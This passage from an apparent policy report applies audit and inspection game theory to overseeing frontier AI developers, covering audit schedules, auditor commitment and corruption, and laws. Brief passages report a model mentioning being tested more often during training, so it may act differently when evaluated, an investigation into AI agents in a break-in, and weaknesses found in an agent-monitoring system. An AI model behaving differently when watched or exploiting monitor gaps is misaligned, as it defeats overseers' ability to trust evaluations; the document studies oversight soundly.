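| Follow-up shares | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Privacy budgets | 1, 1, 1 | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Visibility | 0.21, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.55, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Developer's effort | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.38, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Remaining harm | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Remaining harm, weighted | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Observability gap | 3.31 | 2.74 |

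The gap falls by 17 percent, but the weighted harm falls by only 5 percent, and the total unweighted harm rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59. Much of the improvement in the gap comes from seeing the harm better. An auditor using this method should therefore report the remaining harm alongside the gap. It should also make sure that the weights reflect what society cares about, since Burnat and Davidson warn that an auditor with industry ties could choose weights that make a developer look good.

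Burnat and Davidson show that dividing the privacy budget among harms in proportion to their size is not always best. In their counterexample, two harms have the same size and weight, but as the budgets grow, the statistic for the first harm becomes informative twice as fast as the statistic for the second. With equal budgets, the first statistic is already fairly clear, so the auditor can reduce the gap by moving some of the budget to the second.

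The proposed algorithm repeatedly predicts the developer's response and adjusts both allocations to reduce the gap. A preliminary ablation, which varied one condition at a time, tested it on simulated developers. With all but the smallest privacy budget, the gap was 5 to 14 percent smaller than under equal division when all harms had the same weight, and 20 to 44 percent smaller when the weights differed. With different weights, the gap was also 13 to 20 percent smaller than under division in proportion to the weights, a comparison that better measures what the auditor gains by anticipating the developer's response. With the smallest budget, all the methods did about equally well.

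All of this evidence comes from simulations in which developers respond exactly as the model assumes. Nobody has tested whether real developers respond this way to an announced allocation. Visibility is a score, not a probability of detection, so the gap does not measure how much harm goes undetected. The model also leaves out the fact that larger harms are easier to detect, and it assumes that the developer can't interfere with the noisy statistics. An auditor could look for the predicted shift directly by comparing how many engineers work on each problem before and after the auditor announces its plans.

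### Investigating before auditing

A full audit is expensive, but an auditor can often interview a few employees or read some documents first to find out where an audit is worthwhile. *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen, 2026) adds this step to the security game. The auditor announces its whole strategy, the developer chooses where to commit a violation, and the auditor then investigates and uses any clues it finds to decide where to audit. The investigation may miss a violation or raise suspicion about an area that has none.

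If the decision to audit an area depends only on the clues from that area, the auditor can provably do no better than auditing every area where it finds a clue. It audits the remaining areas at random.

Investigating before auditing can save effort. Suppose the auditor of the two areas has one team and a detection rate of 0.6. Without an investigation, it has to audit testing at a rate of 0.42 and security at 0.83, which takes 1.25 teams. Now suppose a round of interviews that takes little effort produces a clue 60 percent of the time when there is a violation and 10 percent of the time when there isn't. In testing, auditing only after a clue gives a dishonest developer a 60 percent chance of an audit, more than the 42 percent required. Security requires 83 percent, so the auditor also has to audit there 58 percent of the time when there is no clue. If the developer is honest, the auditor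 carries out an average of 0.1 audits in testing and 0.63 in security per period, so one team is usually enough. In about 6 percent of periods, both areas need an audit and the auditor has to bring in extra staff.

Liu and Shen ran simulations with up to 50 targets. In one set, the auditor had a budget of 5 for audits and only 0.1 for investigations, yet investigations substantially improved its results when they were cheap and accurate. In another, they calculated how much more an auditor would have to spend to do equally well without investigating. This extra spending exceeded the cost of the investigations at every level of accuracy they tested.

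These results assume that the auditor knows how reliable its clues are and that the developer can't influence them. If employees of the invented developer were afraid to speak, interviews might reveal only 20 percent of violations. An auditor that still expected 60 percent would audit testing far too rarely, and concealing a failed test would earn the developer 100 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 400 = 52. Even if the auditor knew the true figure, it would need about 1.16 teams. The auditor should therefore choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present. It should also keep some audits random, partly to learn how often its investigations miss something.

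### Areas nobody has listed

A security game starts with a list of targets, and the defender never audits anything missing from it. This is a serious weakness in auditing frontier developers, because they know their own business much better than the auditor does. If the invented developer could gain 200 from a violation in a third area that the auditor had not thought of, it would keep the whole 200 however the auditor divided its time between testing and security.

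The auditor should therefore reserve some of its time for unlisted matters. Suppose a team with perfect detection in the two listed areas uses the spare quarter of its time for a wider search, and that such a search finds any given unlisted violation 60 percent of the time. The developer's chance of being caught is then 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which deters violations worth up to about 53. The violation worth 200 would still gain the developer 125 on average. The reserve can deter only small unlisted violations, but it may uncover a large one, and the auditor can then add that area to its list. However, the auditor can no longer use that time as a margin against errors in its estimates for the listed areas.

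Rangers protecting wildlife face a similar problem, because their records show poaching mainly in places they have patrolled. Perrault and colleagues used a computer model to choose two areas of a national park in Uganda that rangers had rarely visited. In a month, the rangers found three sets of snares there, more than in 91 percent of earlier months. In a later eight-month test covering 27 areas, they found ten times as many snares per kilometre walked where the model had predicted high risk as where it had predicted low risk. This supports looking in neglected places, though the rangers had thousands of past observations to guide them.

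An auditor of AI developers has few past cases to learn from, so it should choose some matters outside its list of audit areas by judgement and others at random. It can make the random choices from records kept for other purposes, such as the developer's payroll, contracts or computing bills, because a project that nobody thought to list still has staff and uses computers. The auditor can also ask employees which parts of the company they would examine. If audits of unlisted matters find more violations per audit than audits of listed areas, the list is out of date and the auditor should redraw it.

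## Scheduling audits over time

An audit rate describes a single period, but an auditor usually deals with the same developer for years. The developer can learn from past audits when to expect the next one and hide problems beforehand. The auditor therefore needs a schedule that deters concealment in every period, including the day after an audit.

### A fixed number of audits

In a sequential inspection game, an inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. Dresher analysed the classic version in 1962, and Maschler adapted it to an inspector who commits first. Von Stengel extended the game to an inspected party that plans several violations.

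Suppose that n periods and m inspections remain. In each period, the inspector decides whether to use an inspection, and the inspected party decides whether to violate. An inspection always uncovers a violation in the same period but never an earlier one. Detection ends the game, and the inspected party loses b times what it would have gained from the violation. The inspected party sees every inspection, so it knows how many are left.

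In equilibrium, the inspector inspects with probability

p = s(n − 1, m − 1) / s(n, m),

where s(n, m) is the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. If the inspector has an inspection for every remaining period, it always inspects.

With one inspection left, the formula reduces to p = 1/(n + b). For a year of four quarters and a penalty factor b of 1, it gives these probabilities.

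| Quarter | Chance of inspection, if it is still unused | Chance at the start of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2/5 |

These probabilities don't depend on how many violations the inspected party has committed or still plans, so an auditor, which knows neither number, can still use them. Von Stengel proves that this independence holds only if the penalty is always the same multiple of the gain.

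If the inspector commits to this schedule, the inspected party complies until the last inspection and then violates in every remaining period. In the example, it violates in three quarters if the inspection comes in the first quarter, two if it comes in the second and one if it comes in the third. On average, it commits 0.2 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 1.2 violations a year.

A one-in-five chance of inspection is enough to deter violations in the first quarter, although a single-period game with the same penalty would require a chance of one half. The lower chance suffices because the schedule leaves room for later violations. A party that is complying when inspected can violate freely afterwards, but one caught violating loses that opportunity.

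### A fresh draw each quarter

An auditor can avoid free quarters by deciding independently each quarter, at random, whether to audit. Suppose the invented developer has one failed test per quarter, audits always detect concealment, and the fine is three times the developer's gain, so b is 3. With exactly one audit a year, the probabilities of an audit in each quarter, if none has happened yet that year, are 1/7, 1/6, 1/5 and 1, and the developer conceals an average of 0.86 failures a year. With an independent draw each quarter at a probability just above 0.25, the auditor still averages about one audit a year, but the developer can never expect to gain by concealing.

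With the usual detection rate of 0.5, the audit rate has to be just above 0.5, which means about two audits a year on average. The number can be as high as one per quarter, and in about one year in sixteen the auditor will have to carry out all four audits, at a cost of 40 instead of the average 20.

Whoever pays for the audits may want to cap them at two a year, which would save about 4 a year on average. But the auditor would have an even chance of using both audits before the last quarter, and a one-in-four chance of using them by the middle of the year. The developer would conceal its failures in the quarters left after both audits were used, causing harm of about 150 a year.

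An auditor that covers several developers can manage the uncertainty more easily. With ten developers, it makes 40 draws a year and carries out about 20 audits. It will need more than 25 in only about 4 percent of years, so it can keep a reserve of five audits and arrange emergency funding for years when it needs more. Von Stengel suggests that an inspection treaty could specify an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomising device, instead of a fixed number.

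### Looking back at old records

The sequential game assumes that a violation leaves no evidence after the period in which it happens. This may be true of a guard who leaves a gate open, but a failed safety test can leave records for years. If the auditor can examine those records later, each audit also covers earlier periods.

Suppose the audit rate is 0.5 and the detection rate is only 0.2, so the chance of detection in any one quarter is 0.1. If the auditor looked only at the current quarter, the developer would gain 60 on average by concealing a failure. If the failure stays open to audit for four quarters, the chance of detection rises to

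1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34.

This chance of detection is above the 0.25 required, so concealment loses the developer about 38 on average. That result holds only if the fine and the forfeiture of the gain still apply a year later and the developer has kept the records. If the developer can keep its gain, the required chance of detection rises to one third, and four quarters are only just enough to reach it.

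The calculation also assumes that each audit is a new chance to find the violation. Suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance that the auditor's method can find this violation at all, and that repeating the method never helps. The chance of detection over four quarters is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 0.19, and the developer gains 25 on average. An auditor that looks back should therefore change its methods or its staff between audits.

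The auditor should have the same number of chances to catch a violation no matter when it occurs. If the contract and the right to see records both end in December, only one audit could catch a failure concealed in the last quarter. The contract should therefore keep those records open to audit for another three quarters. But later audits cannot undo harm that has already happened, so the auditor still has to examine the most dangerous matters promptly.

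### Predictable or random dates

When an auditor announces its dates, a company may work hard just before each audit and relax afterwards. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) analyses when this makes random inspections better than announced ones. In the paper's model, a company works continuously to maintain quality, which changes at random but is more likely to be high if the company works harder. The public cannot see quality until an inspector reveals it. The company earns more when its reputation is better, so publicity about its quality takes the place of a fine. The inspector commits to its inspection policy in advance.

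The company makes a full effort if, at every moment, the average value of

e^(−(r + λ)T)

is at least q = k(r + λ)/λ. Here T is the time until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the company discounts future income, λ is the rate at which quality can change, and k is the cost of effort. A distant inspection provides little incentive, because the company discounts the future and today's effort may no longer affect quality by then.

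For example, let r be 0.1 a year, λ be 1 a year and k be 0.5, so q is 0.55. If the dates are predictable, inspections can be at most 6.5 months apart, or about 1.84 a year. If they are random with a constant chance at every moment, 1.34 a year are enough. Fewer random inspections are needed because the incentive is the same at all times. With fixed dates, the incentive has to be strong enough just after an inspection, and is then stronger than necessary as the next one approaches.

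Predictable inspections can instead be timed for when the inspector has the most to learn. Just after an inspection, the inspector knows the quality of what it inspected and would learn little by returning. If it mainly wants information, it should wait until it is uncertain again. Varas and colleagues find that periodic reviews are best when information matters most and random inspections are best when incentives matter most.

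When both matter, the best policy can begin with a holiday after each inspection. When the holiday ends, the inspector inspects some companies and moves the rest into a pool that is inspected at random. In the example, with a three-month holiday, the inspector would have to inspect 39 percent of companies when it ended and the rest at random, at a rate of 1.34 inspections a year.

The best timing of inspections also depends on the kind of work. *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) studies an agent working on a long project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown. The agent loses its job if an inspection finds that it has neglected its work. Periodic inspections are best if the work mainly speeds up breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly delays breakdowns, because the agent's actions determine its attitude to risk about when it will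 be punished.

One explanation is that neglect changes the chance that the project will still be running on the inspection date. An agent that neglects maintenance may expect a breakdown before a distant inspection, so only the chance of an early inspection worries it. An agent that neglects research delays the breakthrough, so the project will probably still be running when the inspector arrives. Safety testing and information security mostly prevent breakdowns, which favours random audits. Building a better monitoring system is more like research, so an auditor could review it on fixed dates.

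Predictable inspections can also work when companies report their own problems. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a company whose compliance can lapse and return at random times that depend on its efforts. The inspector does best by inspecting periodically and suspending inspections while the company reports that it is not complying. In this model, the company can't restore compliance overnight, so knowing the inspection date helps it less.

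Keeping the date of an AI audit secret matters most for problems the developer could fix shortly beforehand, such as a backlog of unread safety alerts.

### When deterrence lingers

Catching one offender can deter others for a while. Dilmé and Garrett (2015), in *Residual Deterrence*, cite evidence that US bread manufacturers lowered their mark-ups after the government prosecuted price-fixing in their region. Another study found that fining one paper mill for water pollution improved compliance at other mills in the same state over the next year.

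The explanation depends on the cost of moving inspectors. In the main model, the regulator gains from convictions and pays for each period of inspection, as well as for starting or stopping inspections. It doesn't commit to a policy. Firms see convictions but not inspections that don't lead to one. After a conviction, they know the inspectors may still be there because withdrawing them is expensive, so they stop offending for several periods and then gradually start again.

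For a very patient regulator, the number of periods for which offending pauses is approximately the cost of starting and stopping inspections divided by the cost of inspecting for one period, rounded down. If it cost an auditor 20 to assemble a team, 15 to disband it and 10 to keep it working for a quarter, offending would pause for three quarters. Without the costs of starting and stopping, there would be no pause.

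The model also produces a stronger version of the paradox of penalties. A permanent rise in the penalty leads to fewer inspections, and so to fewer convictions and fewer pauses, which raises the average rate of offending in the long run.

An auditor that finds a violation at one frontier developer may see better behaviour at the others for a while. It should not reduce its audit rate to take advantage of this, because developers would soon learn that audits become less frequent after a detection. A published rate that still applies after a detection doesn't depend on how expensive it is to move the audit team.

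### Audit rates that respond to history

An auditor that audits less at first to save money can't deter a violation just by threatening constant audits after one. At an audit rate of 0.4, the invented developer gains 20 on average by concealing a failure. Constant audits would then force it to comply, but complying is worth 0 to it, which is no worse than if it had complied from the start.

The threat of more frequent audits works if audits are costly to the developer. Suppose the usual audit rate is 0.4 per quarter, each audit takes up staff time worth 10 to the developer, and a detected violation leads to an audit every quarter for five years. The extra audits would cost the developer 20 × 0.6 × 10 = 120. Concealment has a 20 percent chance of detection, so the expected cost is 24, which outweighs the gain of 20. A rate of 0.4 would then be enough to deter the developer, instead of the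 0.5 needed without the threat.

*Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) shows how much a committed inspector can gain by using history. The inspector oversees two firms but can visit only one per period. A firm that commits a violation gets a payoff of 1 if the inspector does not visit and −0.7 if the inspector does. To deter a firm that ignores the future, the inspector has to visit it with at least 59 percent probability, so the inspector can't deter two such firms at once.

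In the best schedule, a firm that complies during a visit earns tokens, which reduce its chance of future visits. A firm caught violating faces a visit in every later period. Once one firm has run out of tokens, the other can eventually earn occasional periods without inspection, during which the inspector expects it to violate. The prospect of this reward keeps both firms complying until then.

Solan and Zhao give an example in which everyone values the next period at 90 percent of the current one. If one firm violated in every period, the inspector's total loss would be 10. The best version of an earlier scheme, which sorts firms into three groups by their past behaviour, reduces the loss to 7.456, and the new schedule reduces it to 0.36. An auditor could hardly reward an AI developer with a quarter in which to conceal a failed test, but it could offer quicker reviews or fewer requests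 for documents. The model assumes that inspections never miss a violation, so rewards for a clean record are riskier when the detection rate is low.

Past violations can also weaken future penalties. Suppose the hypothetical developer has deposited 600 and loses half of what remains each time the auditor catches it. The first fine is 300, but the next two are 150 and 75. The chance of detection needed to deter a violation therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.40 and then 0.57. If each audit has a 0.5 chance of detecting a violation, even constant auditing would not be enough after the second fine. The simplest solution is to make the developer refill the deposit after each fine.

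*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies this problem in the sale of answers from AI models. A provider promises to use a particular model but can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. Checkers rerun some of the requests, and a provider they catch cheating loses part of its deposit.

In one set of calculations, using the cheaper model saves the provider a quarter of its daily income, and the provider values each day's income at 95 percent of the previous day's. With an ordinary partial penalty and a uniform audit rate, deterring constant cheating would require a deposit of more than 4.75 times daily income. The deposit is only 0.3 times daily income, so no uniform rate works.

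The proposed scheme audits providers at a baseline rate, and more often when their answers or response times look suspicious. It also takes a larger share of the deposit from providers with a bad record, and keeps part of the deposit at risk for 200 days after a provider asks to leave. With all three measures, a baseline audit rate of 0.145 is enough for deterrence, according to the calculations. If only the response to suspicion is removed, the required rate is 0.370. The other two measures make deterrence possible with a deposit of this size.

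Such a small deposit may not be enough in practice. Two days of cheating would save the provider half a day's income, which is more than the whole deposit. The condition for the new scheme treats the deposit as constant, whereas the condition for uniform rates allows for its decline. The theoretical guarantee also covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate.

In simulations with weak basic penalties, the scheme reduced the profit from the best constant rate of cheating from 13.6 to 6.2 percent of honest income but did not eliminate it. The profit fell to zero when the basic penalty was 30 percent of the deposit. An auditor can use warning signs to decide where to audit more, but it also needs a penalty that remains large and a baseline audit rate that applies even when nothing looks suspicious.

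### Annual audits, release audits and embedded evaluators

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to time an assessment. The developer can choose the date, the assessment can take place at regular intervals, an event can trigger it, or the evaluator can arrive unannounced. The paper recommends continuous assessment, with further investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where this is not yet possible, it suggests periodic reviews with follow-up after particular events.

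An annual audit on a known date leaves a gap just after each visit. In the example based on Varas and colleagues, predictable inspections could be at most 6.5 months apart, so a yearly one would be too rare. The auditor can examine sealed records for the whole year to check past conduct and make a few random visits to check current practice. It can also check the records for signs that staff tidied up for the audit. If staff reviewed 95 percent of safety alerts within a day in the month before the audit but only 70 percent in the month after it, the known date is probably affecting their work.

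An audit before each release is well timed because the developer has not yet earned anything from the release. But it misses models used only internally and changes made after the release, and it may miss problems that appeared earlier. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during training. They warn that some worrying behaviour may become visible during training but no longer show up in tests of the finished model. The auditor should therefore examine saved versions from the training run and also conduct an audit when internal use begins.

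Audits after an incident may come too late to prevent the harm. They can also be rushed. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, they had six days on site and could not question the model involved. Agreeing on access in advance would make such investigations faster.

Embedded evaluators reduce the gaps between visits, but they can't examine everything at once. In the first such assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Staff who work alongside an evaluator may know which systems the evaluator is and isn't examining.

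Suppose an evaluator works at the invented developer all year but can examine only 25 percent of the developer's matters each quarter, and has a 60 percent chance of detecting a violation in a matter it examines. The chance of detecting a particular violation in one quarter is 15 percent, which is too low to deter it. If the evaluator draws the matters at random each quarter and can also examine old records, the chance of detecting the violation within four quarters is 48 percent.

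If an embedded assessment has a fixed end date, the developer can wait until the evaluators leave, just as it can wait for a countable audit budget to run out. The contract should let the evaluators return without notice and examine records from the time they were away.

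## Making the auditor keep its commitment

In the game with the invented developer, committing first cuts the auditor's loss from $20 million to about $5 million (all figures are illustrative). But once the developer complies, the auditor can save $10 million by skipping an audit, and a developer that foresees this has no reason to believe the published audit rate. The design therefore has to make skipping audits unprofitable for the auditor, just as the fine makes concealment unprofitable for the developer.

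### Auditing without commitment

In *The Tax Compliance Game*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1986) worked out what happens when a tax authority decides whom to audit only after seeing everyone's tax returns. Two of them had earlier built a model in which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) announced an audit policy and stuck to it. They came to doubt that taxpayers would believe such announcements, which they call "empty threats", because the policy is usually no longer the best one for the IRS once the returns are in.

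In their model, income is either high or low, and an audit always reveals which. The IRS wants as much revenue as possible after paying for its audits. Some taxpayers are honest by habit, and the others lie if it pays. The IRS has no reason to audit anyone who reports a high income, and it audits reports of low income only if enough of them are false.

Suppose 20 of 100 taxpayers have a high income and owe $10,000 more than the others. The fine for lying is $10,000 and an audit costs $2,000. An audit that exposes a lie brings in $20,000, so auditing pays once more than one in ten reports of low income is false. If all 20 are willing to lie, about nine will lie in equilibrium, and the IRS will audit half of the reports of low income. But if 15 of the 20 are honest by habit, the other five will all lie and the IRS will audit nobody, because 5 false reports out of 85 are too few for audits to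 pay for themselves.

The same thing can happen with safety tests. Suppose one in 20 of the invented developer's tests fails. Even if the developer conceals every failure, only one report of success in 20 is false, so an audit averts 0.05 × 0.5 × 200 = 5 of harm on average and costs 10. An auditor that weighs each audit separately will never audit, and the public will suffer harm of 200 for every 20 tests. An auditor committed to a rate of 0.51 would spend about 97 auditing the 19 true reports of success and prevent that harm.

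*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies the best contract for a principal who cannot commit to auditing. The contract has to give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit, so the principal has to accept some noncompliance. Audits are more likely than they would be with commitment. A lack of commitment therefore doesn't always lead to too few audits, and an observer who only counted audits could miss it.

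Di Porto and two coauthors fitted a model of strategic auditing to Italian tax records. They estimated how much is lost when the auditor doesn't commit to its policy by comparing the existing system with one in which it does. A regulator could do the same for AI developers once it had enough audit records.

### Ways to bind the auditor

A law can oblige the auditor to keep to its audit rate, but *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) points out that courts find it hard to tell whether someone has broken a promise to act at random. An audit rate of 0.51 is such a promise, but anyone can check the draw later if it combines a sealed secret number with a public lottery. The law should therefore require this kind of draw and an audit of every report it selects, and specify who can sue if an audit doesn't happen.

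Ahmadzadeh also describes a way to make inspections credible without a duty to inspect. In his model, a regulator sets a pollution limit for a firm and can inspect the firm first. The regulator can commit to limits but not to inspections. It commits to a limit so strict that the firm would rather close whenever it skips an inspection it ought to make. The regulator gains nothing if the firm closes, so it inspects.

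The counterpart for AI would be a rule that a developer cannot release a model until the auditor has finished every audit the draw selected. If the public would lose 50 from a delayed release, an auditor acting for the public would not skip an audit to save 10. A private auditor might not care about the public's loss, but the developer would press it to finish. This pressure would keep the auditor from skipping audits but might lead it to do them carelessly.

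The auditor is also less tempted to skip audits if it can spend its budget only on audits and has to return the rest, because it then gains nothing by doing fewer. Auditing each of 100 matters with probability 0.51 costs 510 on average. The funder might still gain from cutting that spending, so it should set the budget for several years at a time.

Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, consider a government that can commit to the totals of its audit policy but not to the details, because outsiders cannot check how it divides the audit budget. If the government gives a manager authority over the details and pays that manager according to the totals alone, it can do as well as if it had committed to the whole policy. The head of an AI audit body could earn a bonus for completing the audits due and nothing for saving money. A random draw should determine which matters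 are audited, so that the manager cannot reach the total by picking easy ones.

An auditor is more likely to skip an audit if it can tell from the developer's report that it will find nothing. *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017) describes a scheme in which the agent reports to a mediator, who then picks a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report. Similarly, a third party could give an AI developer's auditor the files it has to check without revealing what the developer claimed about them.

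Audits that find nothing can still be useful. The IRS used to examine a random group of taxpayers line by line, and Graetz and colleagues explain that it did so mainly to learn which other returns to audit. An auditor of AI developers that used its random audits to improve its methods would have less reason to regret those that found nothing.

Reputation can also give the auditor a reason to keep to its published rate. Skipping one audit saves it 10, but if the developer then stops believing the published rate, the auditor's loss rises by about 15 in every later quarter. This deters skipping only if the developer notices and the relationship continues. In the last quarter of a contract, skipping an audit leads to no later loss, so a developer that knows the end date will not believe the published rate. Since the developer will disbelieve the rate in the last quarter anyway, skipping in the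 quarter before leads to no later loss either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first quarter. An auditor with other clients has more to lose, provided those clients can see whether it kept its commitment.

After each audit, the auditor should therefore publish the date, the hours its team spent and the matters it examined. It should also deposit a fingerprint of its working papers with the regulator. A reviewer could then check that the work took place and that nobody has rewritten the papers since.

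### An auditor with interests of its own

So far, the auditor has acted for the public. But a real auditor has salaries to pay, and the developer may be its largest customer. It could save 10 by writing a report without doing the work. Suppose a second team repeats 20 percent of the audits, chosen at random, and always recognises a fake. The auditor then gains nothing on average by faking an audit if getting caught means forfeiting the 10 it saved and losing at least 40 more, since 0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40. This is the no-profitable-evasion condition applied to the auditor.

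Selling a finding is much harder to prevent. Once the auditor has found the concealed failure, reporting it would cost the developer a gain of 100 and a fine of 300, so the developer would pay up to 400 for silence. If a second team would expose the failure 20 percent of the time, silence is still worth 320. The auditor will refuse any offer only if it would lose at least 1,600 when exposed. Raising the developer's fine to 900 would raise the required penalty for the auditor to 4,000, because silence would be worth more to the developer. With the original fine, repeating 80 percent of the audits would lower the required penalty to 100, but it would be very expensive.

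Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, similarly conclude that if an auditor's independence is fairly easy to compromise, the auditor can be useless, and even severe penalties for fraud do not make auditing worthwhile.

A developer can offer an auditor future work, early access to models or jobs instead of cash. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR says it otherwise takes no payment from these companies and chooses its own research methods.

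A developer can also give an auditor too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days to evaluate its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and then received only four, according to NPR. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

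One remedy is to give auditors something to lose. *Restricted competition as a reward for public service. The case of auditors* (1989) proposes limiting the number of licensed auditors so that they earn excess profits, and revoking the licences of those caught helping tax evaders. In its model, this keeps taxpayers honest with a low audit rate. A licence that brought an auditor an extra 10 a year for ten years would put 100 at stake. If 20 percent of audits were repeated, the risk of losing that 100 would stop the auditor from faking audits but not from selling a finding. Restricting licences would also be awkward in a field that already has too few auditors.

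### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it.

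Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers' results.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particulate emissions, but repeated measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

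In a rough calculation for the invented developer, an auditor that reported 7 out of every 59 violations would have an effective detection rate of about 0.12, and the developer would conceal every failure even if the auditor always audited. If the auditor left 80 percent fewer violations unreported, with the same skills and the same fine, the detection rate would be about 0.82, and an audit rate of just over 0.3 would be enough to deter concealment.

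The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also dealt with a physical quantity that a second team could measure again. A second AI auditor can repeat a test on a saved version of a model, but it can less easily repeat an interview or a judgement about a company's safety culture. Still, one warning sign applies to both kinds of audit. If an AI auditor's published scores keep falling just on the safe side of a limit, someone should repeat its tests.

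### Paying for vigilance

A central payer must still decide what to pay the auditor for. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which governments set safety targets and AI companies buy the services of private regulators. They use evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common. They warn against "bounty incentives", which reward a private regulator only for catching unsafe behaviour, and recommend "vigilant incentives", which reward it unless it has missed unsafe behaviour that it should have caught.

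Suppose a thorough auditor spends 10 on its work and a careless one spends nothing. The developer can tell them apart and complies only if the auditor is thorough. If auditors earn a bounty of 30 for each violation they catch, a thorough auditor loses 10, because the developer complies and there is nothing to catch. A careless auditor misses the violations that occur but breaks even, so auditors become careless.

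Suppose every auditor receives a fee of 15 but loses it if a missed violation later comes to light. The thorough auditor earns 5. The careless one earns less only if missed violations come to light more than two thirds of the time. If it must also pay a penalty of 30, a 22 percent chance of discovery is enough. The scheme therefore needs repeated audits or employees willing to report what the auditor missed.

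Agarwal and colleagues' simplest model, in which one AI audits another, also supports paying the auditor a fee for the work itself, because if the audited AI always behaves well, the auditor will keep auditing every time only if doing so has no net cost to it.

### What the laws require

How much a developer controls its auditor depends on who picks and pays the auditor, who can end the audit, what access the auditor is guaranteed, who may publish the results, and what happens after a failure.

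The European Commission has the strongest formal position. Under the AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can require access to the model, including the source code. The developer neither picks nor pays these experts. After a failure, the Commission can impose a fine and restrict or withdraw the model. But the Act does not say how often the Commission must evaluate models, so it does not commit the Commission to an audit rate.

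NPR notes that the Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require developers to hire them. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice must get independent assessments in certain situations (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*).

In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits of frontier developers. But if a developer can still choose and pay its auditor, it is in the same position as the factories in Gujarat before the experiment.

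New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With a gain of 100 and a fine of 1, the invented developer would conceal its failures unless its chance of being caught was at least 99 percent.

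CNBC (2026) reported that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had signed two bills in September to regulate AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors, and SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. In 2025, the policy nonprofit Fathom had proposed that the government license such organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators might depend on AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

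Licensing gives an evaluator something to lose, but the evaluator still depends on developers for work if they can hire whichever licensed organisation is most lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent this. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation.

The FRONTIER Act would bring independent verification organisations into federal law. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026. OpenAI supports this part of the bill and says it would prefer a national requirement for independent assessments to state-by-state ones.

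The White House accord is much weaker. It is a voluntary, one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". Each company can pick an auditor that suits it. CNBC notes that funding, access and reporting remain unsettled.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal tools, broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its findings without approval, and Anthropic can require it to remove only limited kinds of information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. These include customer data, legally privileged communications and some details of how the models are built. If METR thinks Anthropic has made it remove too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed, according to Clubic's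 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and don't need permission. METR is the only evaluator at the top level. A reader of an Anthropic evaluation should check the evaluator's level, because Anthropic may have selected a favourable report from the lowest level for publication.

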